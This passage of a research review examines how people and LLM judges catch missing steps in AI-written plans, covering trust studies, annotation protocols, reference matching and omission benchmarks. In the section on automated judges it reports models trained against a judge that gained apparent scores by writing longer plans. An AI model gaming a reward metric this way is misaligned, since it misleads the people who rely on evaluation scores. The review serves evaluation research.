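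The improvement from 1.52 to 1.76 with explanations looks large and was statistically significant ($p = 0.020$), but the researchers wrote the explanations knowing whether each plan was correct. One explanation points out that the robot never takes the fourth ball to the room where it belongs, and the explanation for a correct plan states that the plan meets the goal. Participants read the explanation before deciding whether to accept the plan. Their score therefore measures how many people act on the right answer when they have it, and is little evidence of whether explanations help people find faults.

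Participants still got 12% of these verdicts wrong, evidently because some misread the screen, misunderstood the question or didn't care. If such errors were equally common when there was no explanation, about half of the 24% error rate there had nothing to do with the difficulty of checking a plan.

Participants did slightly worse when they could ask the model to rewrite part of its plan, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.285$). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted a revised plan too readily, although the same model had written the revision.

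### Plans for a software agent

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 crowd workers used an AI assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a plan for an everyday errand, then carried it out by calling simulated services, such as a bank or an airline. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant began, some could approve or override each action as it happened, some could do both, and some neither.

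All participants worked through the same six errands. The researchers had chosen three plans they considered good and three they considered flawed. After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The table shows results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Errand | Researchers' assessment of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
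|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Puts both trades in one main step | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Lacks a step to look up the card | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Last step matches no available action | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book two flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones. With $t$ and $f$ this close, one could learn almost nothing from approval about whether a plan was good or flawed. The 64 people who could override actions but not edit plans did no better, trusting 89% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones.

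But the three flaws differ in kind, and only one is a plain omission. The currency plan mentions both trades, but it failed because the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule to participants, but a person given the same plan would have made both trades, and a more capable agent might have too. As with the fridge, people trusted a plan that would have worked with a different executor.

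The credit card plan does lack a step for looking up the full card number. The user gives only the last five digits, and He and colleagues write that the assistant can't complete the errand correctly without that lookup. Yet they also report that it did so 78% of the time, which is hard to explain unless the assistant or the simulated bank somehow made up for the missing step. The 79% who trusted this plan were wrong according to the researchers' rating, but the outcomes mostly justified their trust.

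For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was good, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Nearly all the trust in it was therefore misplaced, and nobody could have found the reason by reading the plan. Across all conditions, plans with the top quality rating led to a correct outcome about two-thirds of the time. Almost all the failures happened because the assistant entered a wrong detail or didn't produce a usable action.

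Letting people edit the plans did not help overall. Of the 121 participants who could, 104 changed at least one plan, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 on a five-point scale to 3.6 or 3.7. Editing improved the currency plan because some people split the overloaded step, but the success rate rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%. People also made good plans worse. For the alarms, the success rate was 95% or 89% with the original plan and 75% or 82% when people could edit it.

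The credit card plan was missing a lookup step, and its average quality went from 3.0 to 2.9. Even if some participants noticed the problem, too few added the step to raise the average. Over the whole experiment, participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times. This could be because people notice unnecessary steps more easily than missing ones, but it could also reflect the plans used. Only one of the three flawed plans needed an extra step, the television plan needed a step deleted, and some participants complained that the plans were far too detailed.

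Watching the assistant act helped some people correct a fault that no plan would reveal. When people could override the assistant on the trip to Japan, the share who got the right trip rose from 6% to 23%. He and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success between the four groups, whose averages ranged from 47% to 56%.

### Research ideas after a hundred hours of work

A research proposal is a much looser plan than a list of household steps, and the expert carrying it out can repair it along the way. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas for experiments with language models. Each received a randomly assigned idea within a preferred topic, written either by another researcher or by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper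 about the results.

Expert reviewers scored the proposals in an earlier study, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects. Neither group knew which ideas came from the AI system. All scores are out of 10.

| | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, 24 AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Effectiveness, 19 human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall, 24 AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
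| Overall, 19 human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones, but on average they didn't. After the ideas were carried out, the human ones scored slightly higher on every measure, though the differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Effectiveness scores dropped significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones ($p = 0.003$).

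Before the work was carried out, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that the method would succeed. Reviewers of the completed work could see whether it had. They also raised faults that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, including missing comparisons with existing methods, missing tests of which part of a method mattered (ablations), and high computing costs. A missing comparison is an omission in the plan, so experts could in principle have spotted it in the proposal.

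This is probably the closest parallel to the household plans, but it doesn't show that execution made the gaps visible. The second group of reviewers had a paper and a codebase, and people expect comparisons in a paper that they may not expect in a proposal, so these reviewers may simply have checked for more things.

The people carrying out the ideas also filled many gaps before anyone could count them. They made about three changes to each idea, mostly to details such as the number of examples or the wording of prompts. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist, so the researcher dropped that experiment. In planning terms, the step had a precondition that couldn't be met, and an executor following the plan literally would have stopped there. Si and colleagues excluded one idea because it was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. A plan for going to sleep that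 says only "Go to bed" leaves out the steps in a similar way.

If the second group of reviewers was harsher than the first, that could explain some of the fall in overall scores, which affected both kinds of idea. But harsher reviewing would also have lowered the effectiveness scores of the human ideas, and those barely changed.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, since ideas that score unusually high on a first, noisy rating tend to score lower on a second. But Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within topics rather than picking the AI ideas for their high scores, which makes this explanation much weaker. The 24 AI ideas could still have received high first ratings by chance, but the significance test already allows for that. Regression explains more about the scores of individual ideas than about the group average. The correlation between effectiveness scores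 before and after the work was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, so a proposal's score was little help in predicting how well it would do compared with others of its kind. With so few ideas these figures are imprecise, and a true correlation of 0.5 for the AI ideas would still fit the data.

Other evidence also suggests that results are hard to predict from a description. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used pairs of research ideas whose relative performance was already known, which avoids the problem of some reviewers being stricter than others. In one test of how well it handled new material, a language-model system built to predict the better idea chose correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

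Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and a current model might write proposals that hold up better when carried out. Si and colleagues' later work does not settle this. According to *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), they built software that automatically carries out ideas for training language models and uses the results to search for better ones. This makes execution much cheaper, but the software is meant to improve the ideas, not to check human reviewers' verdicts.

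In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers compared AI proposals with research papers from the same year without being told which was which. They scored the AI proposals 20 points lower on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. Reviewers in the earlier study expected the AI ideas to do better than the human ones, so reviewers may have become more sceptical of well-written proposals.

The comparison also favoured the published papers, because they describe work that someone has already carried out. Reviewers flagged 86% of the AI proposals as machine-written, against 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered some of the scores. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, so it is unknown whether the reviewers were right to expect less of them.

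## Which rating procedures help annotators catch omissions?

A better rating procedure should lower the false acceptance rate without lowering the true acceptance rate, since annotators who reject every plan never overlook a missing step but give useless verdicts. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) report both false acceptances and false rejections when they first asked people to judge machine-written instructions, and they describe how they changed the procedure.

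None of the researchers in this section gave annotators the same plans under different procedures and counted how many known omissions each group found. Their studies show what each kind of form records and, in some cases, how far annotators agree, so how many omissions a form catches must mostly be inferred.

### Looking for critical failures

Chang and colleagues extracted 351,162 sets of instructions from web pages on 14 topics, including cooking, law and electronics, and set aside 7,000 for testing. For each task, a model gets a goal, a list of resources such as ingredients or tools, and the exact number of steps to write. Running thousands of real-world procedures is impractical, so they use the original web instructions as the reference plan.

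Annotators look for critical failures instead of scoring how similar the plan is to the reference. Critical failures are omissions, unneeded actions, contradictions, severe vagueness or other departures from the reference that would prevent the goal from being reached or make the plan unusable.

One task is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the reference plan, the seller notifies the co-owners, waits 30 days in case they want to buy the share, and only then sells to someone else. In the plan written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a notary drafts the notice, the seller posts it and keeps the receipt, and the transfer goes ahead without the 30-day wait. Every step sounds sensible, so without the reference, a reader who doesn't know the law would have no reason to think of a waiting period.

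But a reference alone wasn't enough to make ratings reliable. In pilots with 300 annotations, many annotators flagged any difference from the reference as critical, while others overlooked indisputable failures "masked by coherent surface form". One such failure was a plan to cut a board into five equal pieces and later stack them with the largest on top. This example is a contradiction, so it doesn't show that annotators overlooked missing steps.

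To measure how far the annotators agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For a yes-or-no label, $D_o$ is how often two verdicts on the same plan differ, and $D_e$ is how often they would differ if the verdicts were shuffled among the plans. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the pilots, alpha was 0.273.

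The researchers then rewrote the training several times. The final version defines a critical failure and gives annotators five examples of critical failures and six of acceptable differences. In one task, a plan for house-training a dog never has the owner praise it, which is critical because the dog learns from the praise. In another, a plan for posting a parcel leaves out removing old labels, which is acceptable because the box may be new. Both plans omit a step from the reference, but the second is acceptable because of an assumption about the starting state.

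The form also made annotators click through the goal and every step, and it stayed locked for at least 90 seconds. After a short qualification test, the researchers chose the three people who best understood the task, and each judged 200 plans that required no specialist knowledge. Alpha was now 0.593. Since the annotators found a critical failure in about half of these plans, that alpha means two annotators gave different verdicts roughly 20% of the time. With the same split, the pilot's alpha would correspond to disagreement about 36% of the time.

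### What the higher agreement means

The definition, the examples, the locked form and the choice of annotators all changed before the final round, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Choosing the three people who best understood the researchers' standard would probably have raised agreement even without changes to the training.

Agreement also does not show that the verdicts were right. When annotators all overlook the same missing steps, their agreement about those plans still counts towards a higher alpha.

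The annotators agreed much less about where a plan first went wrong (alpha = 0.307). Some may have rejected the same plan for different reasons, but omissions are also hard to locate. In the apartment example, the missing wait could belong to step 4 of the reference or to the step in the plan that transfers ownership too early. The automated judge recorded it as two separate failures.

Rejecting a plan on this form took more work than approving it, which could make annotators less likely to report omissions. An annotator who found no critical failure chose that option and submitted, while one who found a failure had to describe it and click the steps involved. The 90-second lock reduces but doesn't remove the temptation to approve everything quickly.

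The standard is written for human readers. A missing action is critical only if no other step implies it. "Grab milk" could be taken to imply opening the fridge, so the four-step milk plan might well pass. That works for a person, but an agent that follows instructions literally needs the missing step stated, so researchers would have to change the rule to use the method for robots.

Reference plans also lead judges to reject good plans. The examples of critical failures include a recipe for red lentil dhal that soaks the lentils for 30 minutes instead of the reference's eight hours. Red lentils soften quickly, and many cooks don't soak them at all. The instructions discourage judges from using outside knowledge, so even a judge who knew this would be expected to reject the recipe.

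The reference may also be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged that 96.6% of the reference plans would reasonably achieve their goals, but GPT-4.1 had extracted and filtered the plans itself, so this was not an independent check.

The human annotation cost $3,600, or $18 for each of the 200 plans if all of it went on the final round.

### Automated judges and longer plans

Chang and colleagues had five language models judge the same 200 plans. The models agreed with the majority of the three people on 76.5% to 83.0% of the plans, with GPT-5 the highest. Each person agreed with the others on 84.7% to 88.5%. GPT-5 was not far behind an individual annotator, and it can judge all 7,000 test plans for about $15. These figures measure agreement with people, so a judge that overlooked the same missing steps as the annotators would still score well.

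The researchers then trained a smaller judge on GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the human majority on 80.5% of the plans and cost little to run, so they used it to train other models by rewarding each plan in which it found no critical failure. How well this appeared to work depended heavily on whether they also rewarded the models for keeping their plans close in length to the reference.

| Model | Score before training | After training, length controlled | After training, length not controlled |
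|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 43.5% (1.01 times the reference length) | 54.4% (1.34 times) |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% | 48.6% (1.00 times) | 67.0% (1.53 times) |

For the larger model, nearly two-thirds of the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers controlled length. Some of the longer plans may have been better, because extra words can supply a missing temperature or waiting time. But in early experiments, making a plan longer could raise its score even when the researchers tried not to add information.

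The test therefore asks for a fixed number of steps, each a short sentence with one main action. If a model needs six steps for a task whose reference plan has five, it must merge two or leave one out, so fixing the number could itself cause omissions. The experiments also don't show whether longer plans mislead human annotators in the same way.

### Asking separate questions

Annotators can also answer several questions about a plan instead of one. In *PLASMA*, a study of small planning models, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate plans for 250 everyday goals from 1 to 5 on coverage (how well the plan includes the necessary steps), step order and overall quality.

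| Source of the plans | Coverage | Order | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest trained model (770M) | 3.18 | 3.64 | 3.17 |
| GPT-3 Curie, with examples | 3.75 | 4.27 | 3.75 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, with examples | 4.88 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| People | 4.56 | 4.61 | 4.57 |

The weaker models scored lower on coverage than on order, so the workers evidently noticed that some of these models' plans were incomplete. A single overall rating would not have shown whether the plans were missing steps or had them in the wrong order.

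The overall rating stayed within 0.07 of the coverage rating for all 17 sources the researchers compared. People may care most about missing steps once a form mentions them, or they may have formed one impression of each plan and used it for both ratings, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their own workers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a group that gave only the overall rating. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 78% to 84% of the time, but these figures aren't corrected for chance.

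Brahman and colleagues used a different form for plans that had to cope with an obstacle. Workers could answer that a plan contained all the necessary steps, that it addressed the obstacle only trivially, or that it failed to address it. For the obstacle "you have no money", their example of a trivial answer is a plan that adds the step "find money". This nearly restates the task, and a similar middle option might give annotators a suitable rating for "Go to bed". Pairs of workers agreed at least 94% of the time. However, 93% of the best model's plans got the top answer for one version of the task, and at that rate chance alone would produce about 87% agreement.

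They also retested Huang and colleagues' GPT-3 method on the 88 VirtualHome tasks. Human judges put its correctness at 18.33%, compared with 66.13% in the original study, while human-written programs scored 66.66%, close to their original 70.05%. If the judges had been stricter about everything, they would have marked the human programs down as well. They may have noticed more missing steps in the GPT-3 plans, but differences in the plans could also explain the lower score. The plans ran in the simulator at a somewhat different rate than in the original study, so they were evidently not the same set.

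Su, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *ActPlan-1K*, asked two yes-or-no questions about long household plans, whether the whole plan would reach the goal and whether every step was plausible. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's plans, 43.3% had only plausible steps, but 29.1% reached the goal. At least 14% of its plans therefore failed even though every step was plausible, and an annotator who looks only for bad steps would approve all of these.

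Su and colleagues categorized the errors in a sample of plans and found that missing actions were the most common. One plan omits the step of walking to the sink between taking food from the fridge and placing it in the sink. Their second question works badly for this case because placing food in a sink is plausible, even though it can't be done from across the kitchen.

Separate questions take little more effort than a single one, and they don't penalise a plan for differing from a reference. But annotators still have to think of the missing step themselves.

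### Matching steps with a reference plan

A reference plan can supply the step that the annotator didn't think of. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this for 104 tasks on live websites. They turned experts' notes on the essential stages of each task into a reference plan, then labelled every reference step in one of four ways:

- **matched**, if one step in the machine's plan does the same thing;
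- **partial**, if a step does only some of it, such as filtering for cars made before 2015 when the task was 1992 to 2015;
- **split**, if several smaller steps cover it between them;
- **missing**, if nothing corresponds to it.

Any steps left over in the machine's plan count as unmatched.

In plans that the small model GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary English, 60.6% of reference steps were matched, 5.7% were partially matched, 29.5% were split and 4.2% were missing. The "split" label is useful because the reference plans averaged only three steps, while the model's plans averaged 5.5. Many of the model's plans would have lost points on a simple overlap score for being more detailed.

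A language model assigned the labels. The researchers checked some of its other judgements by hand but not these, so the study doesn't show how accurately people or models can apply the labels.

A missing reference step may be harmless. The model wrote plans in a formal planning language, then revised them after trying them on the website. In the revised plans, the share of missing reference steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, yet the agent completed more of its subgoals. The instructions told the model to list only the remaining steps if it could continue from its earlier plan, so some "missing" steps may already have been done. This can't fully explain the rise, because the share barely changed for plans in ordinary English.

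Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, reduce the comparison to numbers. They had an LLM judge compare plans for analysing customer calls with the best known plan. Precision is the share of the machine's steps that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference steps that the machine's plan contains. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

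A score above 95% counts as "Extremely Good", above 85% as "Very Good", above 75% as "Good" and above 60% as "Acceptable". The milk plan without "open fridge" has 100% precision and 80% recall, so its $F_1$ is 89%, which counts as "Very Good" even though the plan fails at its second step.

The LLM judge's ratings closely matched those of human annotators, but this shows only that they agreed on how similar the plans were to the reference. The judge agreed best with people on all seven criteria when Nathan and colleagues gave it a separate prompt for each one, along with the reference plan. The lowest agreement, 79%, was on whether each step could be carried out as a single operation. Human annotators might also do better with one question at a time, but the experiment tested only language models.

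Matching requires someone to write at least one good reference plan for every task. Several would be better, because a valid but unusual plan would be more likely to match one of them.

### Rubrics and added steps

A rubric lists what any good plan must do, so annotators check requirements instead of comparing two sequences. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to extract ten requirements from each of many research papers. They recruited 25 experts to compare plans for 100 machine-learning goals. For each goal, three experts spent up to 45 minutes each, a total of 225 hours across all goals.

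The experts considered 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan. On an average list of ten, a good plan could therefore lose marks over one or two unnecessary items. This is probably because the requirements come from a finished paper, and some describe that paper's own solution. In one sample rubric, for improving the manuals that language models use for software tools, an item calls for a trial-and-error method, though a different method might also have worked.

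Goel and colleagues also found that the experts were generally lenient and tended to tick an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. For household plans, that would make a vague rubric easy to satisfy. For example, the step "Remove the limescale from the kettle" addresses the requirement "removes limescale" without explaining how. An item such as "the plan names something that dissolves limescale" would be harder to tick by mistake.

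In another procedure, annotators add whatever steps a plan needs, which records exactly what they think is missing. Researchers can then check the additions by running both versions of the plan in a simulator. If the original fails and the edited one works, the annotator has found a real omission. If both work, the annotator may have added a personal preference.

Having annotators edit plans may not help them find many omissions. When He and colleagues let people edit an AI assistant's plans, few seem to have added the missing lookup step. Those participants weren't told to look for gaps, however, and asking annotators directly for missing steps might work better. Editing also takes longer than ticking a box, especially if each edit has to run in a simulator.

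### Two milk plans on each form

Suppose the fridge is closed, as before, but a second, open carton of milk stands beside the glass. A literal agent gets one of two plans. The first is the earlier faulty plan: walk to fridge, grab milk, walk to glass, pour milk into glass. The second uses the open carton: walk to glass, grab milk, pour milk into glass. The reference is the original five-step plan.

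| Form | Faulty plan | Plan using the other carton |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | Yes, unless the annotator notices the closed fridge | Yes |
| Separate ratings | Good order; coverage depends on noticing the fridge | Good order and coverage |
| Critical failures | One missing action, unless the annotator treats it as implied | None, if the annotator accepts the other carton |
| Labels for reference steps | 4 matched, 1 missing | 3 matched, 2 missing |
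| Precision, recall and $F_1$ | 100%, 80%, 89%: "Very Good" | 100%, 60%, 75%: "Acceptable" |
| Rubric item: "opens the fridge" | Fails | Fails |
| Rubric item: "milk is within reach when the agent takes it" | Fails | Passes |
| Adding missing steps | "Open fridge", if noticed | Nothing |

Step matching and $F_1$, like overlap scores, rank the faulty plan above the one that works. They easily detect the missing fridge step, but they require every plan to use the fridge. The first rubric item has the same flaw. The second scores both plans correctly because it describes a condition that must hold, however the agent brings it about.

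The forms without a reference don't penalise the second plan, but they catch the fault in the first only if the annotator notices it. When annotators look for critical failures, the reference draws their attention to the fridge, but they still have to decide whether the difference matters.

### A protocol for judging plans

The following procedure tries to combine these strengths. Researchers have used some of its parts on plans, but nobody has tested the whole.

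1. **Name the executor and the starting state.** For example: "A simulated agent will carry out exactly these steps. It starts in the kitchen with empty hands, and the fridge is closed." The instructions should also state what must be true at the end. The case for this step is an inference, partly from the route experiments by MacMahon and colleagues, in which the same directions worked far better for people than for a literal program.

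2. **Trace the state.** For each step, the annotator writes down what must hold first, whether it does, and what changes. Simulators and plan checkers already work this way. Chang and colleagues made people click on every step, but a click doesn't require them to remember that the fridge is closed. Whether people find more omissions by tracing is untested.

3. **Record omissions before giving a verdict.** The annotator notes what is missing, where it belongs, and whether the named executor would supply it unprompted. That last note gives minor gaps a place of their own, like the middle group in Puig and colleagues' completeness check. Asking for faults first has some support from language models: Goel and colleagues found that an LLM judge became stricter, and agreed better with a stronger one, when it listed a plan's weaknesses before grading. They didn't try this with people.

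4. **Give the verdict, then show the reference.** A plan fails if it has an omission that the executor won't supply, or if the final state doesn't meet the goal. Annotators can then look at a reference plan and revise their verdict, but they should mark a difference as a fault only if they can name the step that fails or the part of the goal that goes unmet. Reference plans have been used on real plans, with mixed results. Showing them last is an inference from the pilots in which annotators flagged harmless differences.

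5. **Test the annotators.** Researchers should mix in complete plans and plans with a step removed, as they would to measure the two acceptance rates. A few of the complete plans should take an unusual route.

A trace of the faulty milk plan would begin like this, in the original kitchen with only one carton:

| Step | What must hold | Does it? | What the annotator writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to fridge | Nothing special | Yes | Agent at fridge, fridge closed |
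| Grab milk | Milk within reach, one hand free | No, the fridge is closed | Missing before this step: "open fridge" |

The annotator then continues the trace as if the fridge were open, to check for other missing steps later in the plan. Approving a plan requires the same trace as rejecting it, so annotators can no longer save time by approving.

Tracing should also help with restated tasks, because the trace of "Go to bed" ends with the agent beside the bed and still awake. It will help less with open-ended tasks such as "Entertain", where annotators have no stated goal to compare with the final state.

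Researchers can produce faulty plans for the tests in the last step with little effort. Brahman and colleagues automatically altered human-written plans to make them incomplete, badly ordered or off-topic, and built about 47,000 sound and flawed examples from 3,000 plans. They used the examples to train a program that checks each step, not to test annotators. An annotator who catches all 20 removed steps in a test probably has a true miss rate below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

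Researchers could test the protocol by randomly assigning annotators to use either it or the plain yes-or-no question on the same set of complete and faulty plans. They would need to compare how often each group accepts faulty plans, how often it rejects complete ones, and how long it takes. Suppose annotators accept 95% of complete plans and 40% of faulty ones with the plain question, but 70% and 10% with the protocol. The protocol would then catch far more faulty plans, but annotators using it would also reject 30% of complete plans, compared with 5% under the plain question.

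| True share of adequate plans | Score with the plain question | Score with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% | 16% |
| 80% | 84% | 58% |

The protocol removes most of the inflation for the weak model. For the strong model, it produces scores 22 points too low, while the plain question produces scores only 4 points too high. So a procedure that suited GPT-2 could be a poor choice for a model that usually writes good plans, unless researchers also measured the error rates and corrected for them.

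## Can AI judges find the steps that people miss?

Tracing every step of a plan by hand is slow, so researchers would like a language model to do some of the work. An LLM judge could replace the annotators, or it could point out possible omissions and leave the verdict to a person. It would have to be right about most plans to replace annotators, but it could help them even if it found only some of the missing steps. People would still need to check its suggestions and not assume that a plan is complete because the model flagged nothing.

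### Judging household actions

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge 100 sequences of household actions from TEACh, a dataset of tasks that people carried out by controlling a simulated agent. The judge model marked actions to remove and gaps to fill, and a second model revised the sequence. The two models repeated this until the judge marked nothing further or five rounds had passed. Here recall is the share of labelled errors that the judge marked, and precision is the share of its marks that were correct.

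| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, with revision | Precision, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The paper's headline figures, 90% recall and 100% precision, come from different judges. The judge with 90% recall had 80% precision, and the one with 100% precision missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 did best overall, with 89% recall and 99% precision in one pairing.

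None of these figures is for missing steps alone, because Hariharan and colleagues pool missing steps with needless and contradictory actions. If 90 of 100 labelled errors were needless actions and 10 were missing steps, a judge that caught every needless action but no missing steps would have 90% recall. Their conference slides list inserting missing steps among the judges' successes, but give no rate. In the paper's example, someone slices bread but never assembles the sandwich, which is easier to notice than someone forgetting to open a fridge.

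People made the labels by hand, but the paper doesn't identify them. It describes the labeling as marking actions necessary or unnecessary, which is better suited to finding needless actions than missing ones. The sequences also record what people did in a simulator, so they probably have few missing steps like the one in the milk plan.

### Does a judge need to be able to solve the task?

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, are much less confident in LLM judges. In their system, a language model translates a task into a formal planning language and a conventional solver finds the plan. They used GPT-5-mini to compare the plans, translated back into English, with known answers. They warn that a judge that can't solve a task may not be able to tell whether a solution is right.

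To see how stable the verdicts were, the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge the same results three times. For plans that GPT-5.4 wrote without the solver, the highest and lowest of the three success rates differed by 6.8 points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points at most. For the solver's plans, the average difference was 3.7 points. These figures understate how often verdicts changed, because a plan that goes from pass to fail can cancel out one that goes from fail to pass.

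The test doesn't settle the argument, though, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict three times. This judge was also given the answer, so it didn't need to solve the task, and checking can be much easier than solving. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 had an $F_1$ of 0.93 when it judged words one at a time, but 0.67 when it listed all the words that fit.

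For omissions, however, the warning seems right. A reviewer can check an extra item by looking at it, but has to think of a missing one, which is the same work as writing the list. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models caught extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. On the word-rule keys, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate on correct keys by 30 points for extra items and 9 points for omissions, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. A judge might likewise check all four steps of the faulty milk plan correctly without thinking of the fridge.

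Reasoning removed most of the difficulty when the rule was explicit. Even at a low setting, it raised GPT-5.1's score for listing the words to 0.98, because the model could test each word in turn. Reasoning helped less reliably when models wrote tests for computer programs from a prose description. Claude Opus 4.8 improved a great deal, but GPT-5.1 didn't improve. A plan judge is closer to the first case if it has a simulator's list of preconditions, and closer to the second if it has only the task's name.

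### Tests with known gaps

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) isolates the problem of noticing missing text. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and the models had to name the deleted lines. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average $F_1$ of 71%. Three models also had to find inserted lines, and scored about 57 points higher on that task on average.

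Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to each other, because a gap gives the model nothing to attend to. When they put a marker in place of each missing line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Scores were also lower when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that models may struggle with plans that lack a single step. The models tested are now old, but they were given the complete original, which a plan judge usually doesn't have.

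Newer models still have trouble with everyday procedures. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed a step from each of 6,885 sets of wikiHow instructions, marked the gap and offered four candidates to fill it. GPT-5.6-sol chose correctly 73.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the wrong candidates were close variants of the right one, so not every error means the model didn't know what was missing. But the models were shown where the gap was, and finding it is the hardest part of judging a plan. *StepBench* has no task in which the model must notice an unmarked gap.

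*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of unmarked gaps. The researchers took notes of medical consultations, removed one fact from some, and added or altered one in others. They then measured how often an AI judge, given the consultation transcript and the note, scored the flawed note below the intact version. Chance would give 50%. Across eight simple judge designs, the flawed note scored lower 79–94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, and 50–63% of the time when one was omitted.

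In practice a judge sees one note, with no intact version beside it, and has to decide whether to flag it.

| Judge | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when the note was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accuracy and completeness, average of eight tries | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Answers yes or no on both, average of eight tries | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists the important facts, then checks each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
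| Does the same within one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two judges are close to useless because they flag complete notes almost as often as incomplete ones. Rewording the question and taking more votes didn't fix this. Listing the facts and checking them separately helped, but even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes.

When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its ability to tell the two versions apart rose only from 57% to 63%. With a separate verdict on each fact, the figure was 79%. Hariharan and colleagues' judge similarly commented on each action in a sequence, but it covered missing steps only in a single open question at the end.

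A plan judge could instead trace the state, as in the protocol for annotators, and give a separate answer for each precondition. This may work less well than it did for medical notes, where the transcript supplied the facts. A plan judge has to list the preconditions from its own knowledge, and if it leaves out "the fridge must be open", it won't check whether the fridge is open.

The results also depend on which omissions count as important. When Fox and colleagues let the listing method flag notes for missing less important facts, it caught 59% of the incomplete notes but also flagged 36% of the complete ones. Good notes often leave out minor facts, just as good household instructions leave out minor steps.

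### Suggestions for a person to check

An AI judge that misses most omissions is a poor replacement for annotators but may still be a useful assistant. A person can check a specific claim, such as "The fridge is closed when the agent grabs the milk", in seconds. On real medical notes, the listing method flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and 34 of its flags appeared to name that omission.

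People and models may also miss different things. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of other errors. If annotators of plans behave similarly, they would miss most omissions but, unlike the models, would be about as likely to catch an omission as any other error.

How much an assistant helps depends on what people do when it raises nothing. Suppose annotators catch 60% of missing steps unaided, the judge catches 37% regardless of which ones people would notice, and annotators accept every correct suggestion. Together they catch

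$$0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.60 \approx 75\%.$$

But if annotators read less carefully when the judge finds no fault, and catch only 37% of the omissions it missed, the total share caught falls back to 60%.

False alarms matter more when fewer plans have omissions. With the last judge in the table, about 60% of flags would be right if 20% of plans had an omission, but only about 24% if 5% did. At 5%, annotators who trusted every flag would reject about three sound plans for each faulty one the judge caught.

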